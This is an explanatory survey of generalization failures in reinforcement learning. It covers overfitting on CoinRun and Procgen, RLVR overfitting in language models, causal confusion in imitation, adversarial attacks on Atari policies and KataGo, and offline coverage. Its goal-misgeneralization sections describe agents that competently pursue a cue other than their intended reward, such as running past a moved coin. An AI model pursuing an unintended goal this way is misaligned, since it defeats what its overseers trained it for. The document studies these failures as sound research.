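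This result proves that an agent's score on a fixed sequence of levels can rise even if the agent learns almost nothing beyond that sequence. It doesn't prove that every Atari agent memorizes, because an agent in this set-up has met perhaps twenty levels. The Zelda experiments found a similar problem. An agent trained on a single handmade level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four handmade levels.

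### Random labels and random rewards

Overfitting this severe requires a network that can memorize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether image classifiers can. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. A standard network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78 percent, which is chance. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11 percent.

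When trained on the true labels, still without any technique to discourage memorizing, the CIFAR-10 network scored 85.75 percent on the test. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 14 points with real labels and 90 points with random ones, although the network and training procedure were the same. Evidently, the capacity to memorize is not enough to make a network generalize badly, and a low training error is no evidence that a network has learned a pattern.

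Reinforcement learning has no labels to shuffle, so Zhang, Ballas and Pineau randomized the reward instead. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step, they divided the range of the pole's angle into three bins. With probability p, they multiplied each bin's reward by a random number between −1 and 1. These multipliers stayed fixed for a given seed and differed between seeds. The researchers trained the agent on the altered rewards and scored it on the original ones.

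Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds instead learned the true signal until p reached 1, when no true signal was left and performance collapsed. In Thrower, random rewards were also easy to memorize for one seed and much harder for 100.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the Cartpole failure to a lack of capacity, which is hard to accept because the network had hundreds of thousands of weights, while three bins and 100 seeds give at most 300 multipliers. A likelier reason is that the agent's input didn't identify the seed. The input was the position and speed of the cart and pole, which after a few steps are much the same for every seed, so the multipliers would have averaged out like noise. Cartpole is also an easy test. Any policy that finds some positive reward can get more by keeping the pole up, and so does well on the original reward too.

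Their third version is much closer to the image experiment. It turns MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement learning task. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image, and each move up, down, left or right uncovers a small square. After every move it guesses the digit. A correct guess earns 1 point and ends the episode, and the agent fails if it hasn't guessed correctly after 100 moves. Each image is a context that the agent can recognize. As the experimenters randomized more labels, test performance fell, but the agent could still learn all 10,000 training images perfectly. It could do this only after they replaced its network with a larger one, ResNet-18, so network capacity was what had limited memorization in this task.

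Even with true labels, the agent had a gap between training and test performance after training on 10,000 images, and this gap was larger than that of a baseline that saw the whole image. The agent can uncover the same image in many ways, each of which leaves a different partial view to learn.

### Measuring the gap

The standard measurement needs a supply of contexts from one source, which is why researchers turned to games with generated levels. It goes as follows:

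1. Choose a number N and generate N training levels.
2. Train for a fixed number of steps, drawing a level from these N at the start of each episode.
3. Freeze the policy and record its average score on the training levels.
4. Record its average score on levels from the same generator that it has never met.
5. Repeat with other values of N and several random seeds, and plot both averages against N.

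The distance between the two curves is the gap, and the point where they meet shows how many levels the agent needed.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right of the level. They trained every agent for 256 million steps, regardless of N, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network from early work on Atari and by a deeper one called IMPALA.

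| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. It had trained for as many steps as an agent that almost never saw the same level twice. Training longer on the same levels does not make up for having too few of them.

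Mazes required many more training levels. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the goal while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Cobbe and colleagues report a sizeable gap between training and test performance even at 20,000 training levels. In their nearest measurements, the gap was 11.7 points with 16,000 levels (99.2 percent in training, 87.5 percent in the test) and 5.6 points with 32,000, and it disappeared at 128,000.

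Procgen extended the measurement to all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, enlarging it further also raised the training score. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum: what an agent learns on easy levels helps it solve hard ones that it would otherwise never have solved.

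### The error from a finite set of test levels

Suppose an agent would solve 80 percent of all the levels a generator can make, and that each level is one it either always solves or always fails. Someone tests it on 100 levels. The standard error of the measured success rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, so the measured rate will fall between about 72 and 88 percent in 95 tests out of 100. If the agent solved 95 percent of its training levels, the true gap is 15 points, and the measured gap could easily be 8 or 22. Playing each test level a hundred times would not help, since the result on a given level never changes. Only more levels help, and slowly. With 1,000 levels the range is 2.5 points either way, and with 10,000 it is 0.8.

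The training score has no error of this kind if the agent plays every training level, because those levels are the whole population of interest. When play involves chance, repeating levels removes some noise, but not the noise from the choice of levels.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared two network designs on Heist, a Procgen game of locks and keys. By default, Procgen picks new test levels for each evaluation. Keshari drew test levels three times for the same trained agents, with 128 episodes per draw, and the p-value for the difference in test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the results supported a claim that the designs differ depended on the draw. Testing both agents on the same levels removes some of this noise, but the result might not hold on other levels.

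### What narrows the gap

Training on more levels reduces overfitting most, as the CoinRun table shows, but outside a simulator more levels may be expensive. A larger network also helps. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the larger IMPALA network solved 80 percent of new levels and the small network solved 71 percent. Larger networks also generalized better in Procgen. A larger network has more capacity to memorize, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had already found that this capacity is a poor predictor of how well a network generalizes.

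Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues then tested four techniques from supervised learning on 500 levels: penalizing large weights (L2 regularization), switching off random units during training (dropout), covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles (a form of data augmentation), and rescaling the signals inside the network (batch normalization). All four raised the test score, though dropout raised it less than L2 regularization did. Combining three of them gained little over the best one alone, which suggests that they correct much the same problem. Two ways of adding randomness to the agent's actions, which have no direct equivalent for a classifier, did better than any of the four. A random action takes the agent off its usual path, so it has to cope with situations that a memorized route would never reach.

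These techniques do not work everywhere. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition in which the winners found that randomly shifting the image helped, while the second-placed team gained nothing from augmentation but a lot from L2 regularization and careful tuning. Scores were scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible. After training on 200 levels per game, the winners scored 0.61 on new levels, compared with 0.20 for the organizers' baseline. With no limit on the number of training levels, the winners scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37. Even with unlimited levels, the agents were far from perfect because training lasted only 8 million steps.

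The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. Most configurations scored about 0.9 on their training levels. The best score on new levels was 0.674, from a network that averages its image features over the whole picture, using images of 112 by 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 by 64. Its gap was 0.23, compared with about 0.3 for the same network at 48 by 48 pixels. The best standard IMPALA network scored 0.527 on new levels. Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, so part of what had looked like memorization may have been due to images that didn't show those objects clearly. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports better results on new levels in four Procgen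 games from a penalty that favours simpler functions.

Keshari questions how much one can learn from the gap between scores on training levels and new levels without a comparison with random play. In Heist, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones, while random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 respectively. The agents did no better than chance on new levels, even though the gap of 3.94 suggests partial transfer. A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that has learned nothing has no gap.

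The score also depends on how the agent picks its actions. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and the tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari looked at the evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and nine of those sampled actions without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation.

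### Language models and small sets of problems

A language model trained with RLVR overfits when it does better on the training problems than on new ones of the same kind. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for twenty passes through the MATH training set, a collection of competition problems. For the first five passes, success rates on training and held-out problems rose together. After that, the training score climbed from 68.7 to 77.1 percent while the held-out score stayed near 72. The evidence of overfitting is that the training score kept rising after the held-out score had stopped. The difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of overfitting, because the training score started below the held-out one and the two sets of problems may not be equally hard.

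This is milder than in CoinRun, because the held-out score levelled off instead of falling. But the model did get worse in a way that score doesn't measure. On two harder benchmarks, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while its success rate on a single attempt hardly changed. *RLoop* (2025) describes a similar divergence between training reward and validation performance, and finds that a model trained with RLVR keeps learning to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others.

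One result seems to contradict all this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem, and repeated this with different problems. Training on one of them raised the score on 500 MATH test problems from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as training on 1,209 problems. In another run, the only training problem was an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Accuracy on it levelled off within 100 steps, but average test performance went on improving for more than a thousand. After about 1,400 steps the model did overfit. Its answers to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

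One problem can't have taught the model algebra, geometry and number theory. It had already learned mathematics and could do most of the sail problem before this training. Rewarding it only for varied output, without checking its answers, raised the test score by 27 points, and Wang and colleagues trace part of the gain in some of their runs to better formatting. Leaked test answers can also inflate such scores, but that is a fault in the data. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and has to learn everything about the game from its training levels, whereas this model only had to start using what it had already learned. The same would be true of a pretrained model in supervised training, so the result is no evidence that reinforcement learning itself protects against overfitting.

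### Whether the failure carries over unchanged

For contexts that the policy cannot influence, overfitting passes the strict test. It has the same cause as in supervised learning, a flexible network trained on too few independent samples, and the same symptom, success on the training samples and failure on new ones. It is also measured by the same held-out comparison. In CoinRun even the quantity is the same, because the share of levels solved is an accuracy calculated over levels instead of images. The measurement is the same kind in both settings, but doing it soundly in reinforcement learning takes more care over the score from random play and the rule for choosing actions, since a classifier's chance level is usually known and it normally gives its most likely answer.

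Reinforcement learning agents can memorize as supervised models do, but an agent can memorize what is specific to a context only if it can tell which context it is in. It can tell in the MNIST task, but probably not in Cartpole with 100 seeds. Similarly, a classifier couldn't memorize the label of each training example if the same image appeared with several different labels.

The equivalence fails once the policy affects which contexts it trains on. Justesen and colleagues also tried a generator that made levels slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. In Boulderdash, a game about digging for gems, the agents stalled at about a fifth of full difficulty and so trained only on easy levels. They scored 4.86 on the hardest generated levels, while agents that had trained at full difficulty throughout scored 8.32. Since the training levels came from a different distribution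 than the test levels, a gap between training and test scores would have reflected both overfitting and distribution shift.

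## Misleading cues and adversarial inputs

A held-out test set catches overfitting because new levels don't share the coincidental patterns in the training levels. But if a pattern holds in every level the generator can make, it also holds in the test levels, so an agent that relies on it still passes. Liu and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a non-causal relation that is present in the training data and changes at test time. The feature involved, here called a spurious cue, is correlated with the right answer or with reward in training but may not be after deployment.

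### Two rules that fit the same data

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) mentions an old story, possibly a legend, about a classifier that was supposed to recognize tanks but recognized the weather instead. Suppose every photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every photograph without one on a sunny day. The rules "say yes if there is a tank" and "say yes if it is cloudy" then give the same answer on every picture, so they have the same training and held-out loss, and more pictures from the same source would not distinguish them. On new pictures where half of those with tanks and half of those without are cloudy, the tank rule is still always right, but the weather rule is right only half the time.

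Training nevertheless produces one particular function. Which one depends on the inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some functions over others that fit equally well. *CIVIL* (2025), on robots that learn from demonstrations, has an example simple enough to calculate. A person teaches a robot to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration the cup stands next to a bowl. Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl along the table, each measured from its own average. Because the distance between them never varies, b = c in all the training data. The hand should go to c, and the robot learns a weighted sum:

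û = w₁c + w₂b

Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero adjusts them equally, since the two inputs are identical, and ends at one half each. If someone then moves the bowl 20 centimetres, the hand misses the cup by 10 centimetres. Adding demonstrations of the old kind doesn't change this. But a single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else leaves w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 as the only exact solution, and training reaches it if it continues until the model fits that demonstration too.

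### The moved coin

In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, far more levels than an agent needs to avoid overfitting in this game. When the researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place, the agents still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

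A success rate alone doesn't show this, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A program that chose at random between moving, jumping and ducking to the right collected 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the 3.6-point difference is not due to chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent gained it merely by surviving longer. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

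Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the rate at which a policy that ignored the coin would touch it anyway. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level missed it slightly less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Other evidence suggests that this influence was very small. The value function gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help and concluded from the results that its internal features did not represent the coin at all.

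The behaviour could reflect a rule of "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since the training levels also ended at a wall. To tell these rules apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The value function, however, gave its highest values just before the wall. Although the policy and the value function had trained together on the same data, they had learned to rely on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

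In all these tests, the experimenter guesses the cue, builds situations in which the cue and the goal point to different actions, counts how often the agent follows each or neither, and compares the counts with those of a policy that ignores the goal. The same method applies to a classifier, with photos of tanks on sunny days in place of levels with moved coins, but in both cases it only finds cues that somebody has thought of.

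### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

Including a small share of training levels in which the cue and the goal diverge may not be enough to prevent a policy from learning to follow the cue. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that explains why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of these levels, a policy that follows the cue perfectly loses at most 1 in each of them and nothing in the others. Its average return is therefore within α of the best possible. If one level in a thousand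 is of this kind, for example, the policy gives up at most 0.001 of return. When training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the cue-following policy, though the theorem does not show that it will.

In experiments where a simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze, ordinary training failed until about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the usual cue was instead a dish under the cheese, 1 percent was enough. There is therefore no general safe percentage, and the 2 percent figure applies only to CoinRun.

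Their remedy is to train the agent more often on levels where its policy has high regret, instead of sampling levels at a fixed rate. Regret is the best achievable return in a level minus the return the policy gets. An automatic opponent searches for these levels throughout training. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels until the habit earns little reward. When 1 percent of levels were exceptional, every version of this method solved the corner maze. The most flexible version, given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three environments tested, even when only one level in 100,000 was exceptional. When it had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The method also needs a simulator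 that can produce the exceptional levels and a reward that is correct in them.

When no training level separates two cues, which one an agent follows depends on details that are hard to foresee. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours and tested each on 276 pairs. These agents tended to favour shape over colour. The second experiment was broader because it varied the objects systematically, while Langosco and colleagues tested only one pair. But it used different mazes and drawings, so it doesn't show that the first agent should have favoured shape. Brown and Young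 also trained agents on one target and then another, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong target

The lava-world agents that bumped into a wall for a hundred steps had lost their competence in the changed layout, but the CoinRun agents had kept theirs. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent gets a low return under changed conditions because it competently pursues something other than what its reward was for. The reward function isn't the cause, because it rewards collecting the coin and the agent doesn't collect it.

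To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing a goal from a list of possible goals, and gives the path a probability p_agt(τ). The other treats it as a device that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal, and gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization means a low return together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the paths. They tested this on paths constructed for the test in a 20-by-20 grid. For an agent that walks efficiently to where the goal used to be, the goal explanation made the path about eight million times as probable as the device explanation did. For one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, the device explanation gave the higher probability. The definition therefore works where one can list every goal. One can't do that in CoinRun, and they concede that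 the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

It is unclear whether the wrong-target failure has a true counterpart in supervised learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues liken it to shortcut learning, in which a supervised model relies on an easy cue, but say that the shortcut here is a reward function. Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are hard to disentangle in a classifier. In reinforcement learning, one can separate knowing how the world responds to actions from knowing what is worth reaching, but a classifier has a single mapping that cannot be divided this way.

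Still, like the CoinRun agent, the tank classifier can competently perform the wrong task. It may answer at random when shown a blurred photograph, which is a loss of competence. But when shown a tank in sunshine, it answers "no" every time, which would be correct if the question were about the weather. As in CoinRun, the cause is a cue that coincided with the intended target during training, and the test is to separate the two.

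A classifier that relies on the weather gives one wrong answer per picture, whereas an agent with the wrong goal takes hundreds of actions to pursue it and works around obstacles. Langosco and colleagues therefore regard this failure as potentially more dangerous than incompetence. By the strict criterion, it counts as an altered failure.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two objects' scores to predict which one the agent would reach more often. On pairs held out from the fitting, the predictions were right 90 percent of the time, so the preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training had required that. But a network that simply responds more strongly to objects that look more like its training target would also produce a consistent ranking, so while consistency is good evidence that the behaviour is predictable,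 it is weak evidence that the network has anything like a goal.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A policy can also learn by imitation, from a record of what an expert observed and did. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's action as the label. The resulting policy acts in the world, so its reliance on spurious cues has a kind of consequence that the tank classifier's does not.

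de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it drives on towards the pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked out, has to use the pedestrian as its cue and drives well. De Haan and colleagues define the failure as mistaking something that goes along with the expert's action for its cause. Its telltale sign is that a policy does worse when it has more information.

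They demonstrated the effect by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same return as ordinary policies, or never reached it. In Pong, these policies predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the ordinary policies did, but played worse.

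De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results from a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received only the current overhead image, and the other also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
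| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures are noisy, and the one for the network with history has a spread of 5.72. But the network that did worse on the held-out data drove better on all three measures. A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. If an expert changes action only once in twenty steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right on 95 percent of held-out steps, but when put in control it repeats its starting action forever. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. A version known as the inertia problem affects driving policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

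Trial and error has an advantage over imitation here. An agent that learned to drive by reward in a simulator would meet pedestrians with the brake light off, hit them and lose reward, so its own practice would break the correlation between the light and the right action. De Haan and colleagues exploit this by training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, letting it drive with different subsets, and keeping the one with the highest return. But practice only breaks correlations that the agent's actions can change. A CoinRun agent can't move the coin away from the end of the level, so 200 million steps of practice left that cue intact. An offline learner gets no practice, so the brake light misleads it as much as it misleads an imitator.

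Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or just covariate shift caused by the policy's own actions. The problem is unsolved either way. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that robot policies still tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It finds that each instance of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or expensive expert help during training, and that nobody has shown that any of the specific fixes works on another instance.

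### Small changes chosen to cause an error

Spurious cues fail when circumstances happen to change. An adversarial input is one that someone chooses because it causes an error. The attacker typically changes an ordinary input too slightly for a person to notice, or creates an unusual situation that would not otherwise arise. These attacks target a network that has already been trained; tampering with the training data is a separate danger.

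The usual method of constructing an adversarial input for an image classifier uses the gradient of the loss. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights so that the loss falls. The same calculation can show how the loss responds to each pixel, and every pixel can then be shifted by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the loss. Each shift is harmless alone, but their effects add up. If a function multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of size w and sums the results, shifting every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εnw. Shifting every pixel by ε in a random direction typically changes it by only ε√n·w, because most of the shifts cancel. For an input of 28,224 numbers, the chosen change has 168 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for this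 method to work.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to policies for four Atari games. Each policy's input was four small grey images, 28,224 numbers in all. These inputs have no correct label, so they treated the action the policy rated highest as correct and changed the images to lower that action's rating. They trained policies with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, and measured the average return over ten games while they altered the input.

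With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. Changing a few pixels by a lot often lowered the return even more than changing all of them slightly. In Pong, for instance, this could create what looked like a second ball. Changes calculated on one policy also lowered the return of policies trained separately for the same game, even with a different algorithm, though by less.

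One step on the ordinary scale of 256 grey levels is about 0.004, so saving the picture as a normal image file would erase a change of 0.001. To use such a small change, an attacker would need access to the network's numerical inputs, not just to the screen in front of the camera. Larger changes don't have this limitation.

The standard way to report such results is to plot return (or accuracy, for a classifier) against the size limit ε. The value at ε = 0 is normal performance, and the slope shows how quickly performance falls as ε grows. The plot also needs a second curve for random noise of the same size, because a policy that fails under both is fragile in general, not only to adversarially chosen changes. Gu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested chosen against random sensor readings.

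Both curves are upper bounds on worst-case performance, since a better attack might do more harm. The bound is looser for policies because the attack of Huang and colleagues tries to change the action in every frame, and in many frames the action hardly matters. An attack that planned ahead could concentrate on the few frames in which a mistake loses the game. The cause and the procedure are the same as for classifiers, but a given error rate per frame may barely affect a policy's performance or almost completely ruin it.

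### Weak players that beat strong Go programs

Go leaves little room for invisible changes, because an opponent can only place stones on legal points, in full view. Go programs are also far stronger than people on average, so one might expect them to be hard to exploit.

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent, called the adversary, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97 percent of games against a 2022 version that examined 4,096 positions ("visits") before each move, and could still win when KataGo examined ten million. It loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards a position that rarely arises otherwise. In this position, KataGo's stones form a ring that is in danger, but KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. One of the researchers learned the strategy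 and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had been starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the program learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a network that processes the whole board at once, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks used in earlier programs, which combine information from small neighbourhoods. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

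| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which uses no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
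| Program after nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted version of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made each program good at beating the attacks it had trained against, and learning to resist a known attack took little computation compared with finding a new one. More search also helped, as the two rows for the separately trained adversary show. But that adversary needed less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the program it beat. People find the variants of the ring attack much alike and about equally easy to stop, yet the programs learned to stop one and lost to the next. The most recent network tested, KataGo's from May 2024, still lost to the attackers, although its training data already included both the gift attack and a ring attack.

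Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether such programs should still be called superhuman. Go is an example of how far worst-case performance can fall below average performance.

The ring attack also worked against the vision transformer, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself and so seldom meets positions that neither side seeks out. If they are right, the weakness resembles vulnerability to adversarial images but comes from how a reinforcement learner gathers its data. They have not ruled out deep learning in general as the source.

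### Are fragile features the common cause?

One theory would explain both misleading cues and adversarial inputs. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is predictive if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is fragile if that average drops to zero or below when an adversary can alter each x slightly. Training favors predictive features whether or not they are fragile, so a network uses both kinds. The position of the coin also fits this description if larger changes are allowed, since "the end of the level" predicted reward perfectly until someone moved the coin.

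Their main evidence came from altering training images slightly, so that a network put each in the wrong class, and then relabelling the images to match. To a person, the new labels were wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that hold in real images. Huang and colleagues' finding that adversarial inputs transfer between separately trained policies also supports this conclusion, because two policies are more likely to share a weakness if it lies in features of the game than if it is a quirk of one network.

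The theory doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled a network but contained no patterns another network could learn from, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. The linear calculation above doesn't require predictive features either. It only requires many weights whose effects an attacker can push in the same direction.

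The two failures also have different causes and so need different remedies. When the coin moves, the agent still recognizes the end of the level correctly, but the link between that place and the reward has changed. In an adversarial image, the link between the pattern and the label still holds, but someone has faked the pattern. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels helped a lot in CoinRun because it made the cue a worse predictor of reward. No comparable addition of examples has worked in Go.

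Go is the hardest case for the theory, because a preference for fragile features over sound ones doesn't explain why a program fails to learn a sound feature that its games depend on. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program judges whether stones are safe by a local rule that works for ordinary groups and fails for large rings, which would make the rule a fragile feature as the theory defines it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, the developer added that the successful attack on the vision transformer was still a ring attack. But the defensive training had included many games whose outcome depended on recognizing a ring. The sound feature was therefore both predictive and available, and the programs still hadn't learned it in a form that covered the next variant.

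## Gaps in the training data

One suspected cause of the Go programs' weakness is that large rings of stones seldom came up in their practice games. Supervised models have the same trouble with rare inputs. An image classifier trained on ten thousand pictures of dogs and six of wolves will be unreliable on wolves, even if all six wolf pictures are labeled correctly. A policy's training data have to include actions as well as situations. Coverage is how well the data represent the situations the trained policy will reach and the actions it will take in them.

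Suppose the delivery robot's makers train a new policy offline from last year's logs, and the old policy nearly always took the lift. The logs then contain thousands of visits to the foot of the freight ramp but almost no record of what happens on it. A new policy that prefers the ramp may therefore fail there.

### The concentrability coefficient

Theorists measure such gaps with the concentrability coefficient. Let μ(s, a) be the share of records in which the robot was in state s and took action a, and let d(s, a) be the share of steps on which the new policy would do the same. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

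C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If e(s, a) is the size of a model's error for that state and action, then

Σ d(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a)

because each d is at most C times the matching μ. The left side is the average error that the new policy will meet, and the sum on the right is the average error in the data.

For example, suppose that in a log of 10,000 departures from the lobby, the old policy took the ramp ten times and the lift every other time. The new policy always takes the ramp, so the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking it to the old policy's is 1/0.001 = 1,000. If a model predicts the delivery time exactly for the lift but is wrong by 10 minutes for the ramp, its average error over the log is 0.01 minutes, which makes it look very accurate. Under the new policy, its average error is 10 minutes, 1,000 times as large.

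That factor is an upper limit. A model that was wrong by 0.01 minutes on both routes would be just as accurate for the new policy. Many training methods minimize the squared error, which can also grow 1,000-fold, but the typical error (its square root) then grows by a factor of at most √1,000, or about 32. If the log contains no ramp trips, the ratio is infinite and the formula puts no limit on the error.

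The coefficient depends on both the policy and the dataset. A policy that acts the same way as the one that produced the dataset has a coefficient of 1. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) includes a small constructed problem in which the first-step records are split evenly between two actions, and the best policy has a coefficient of 2.

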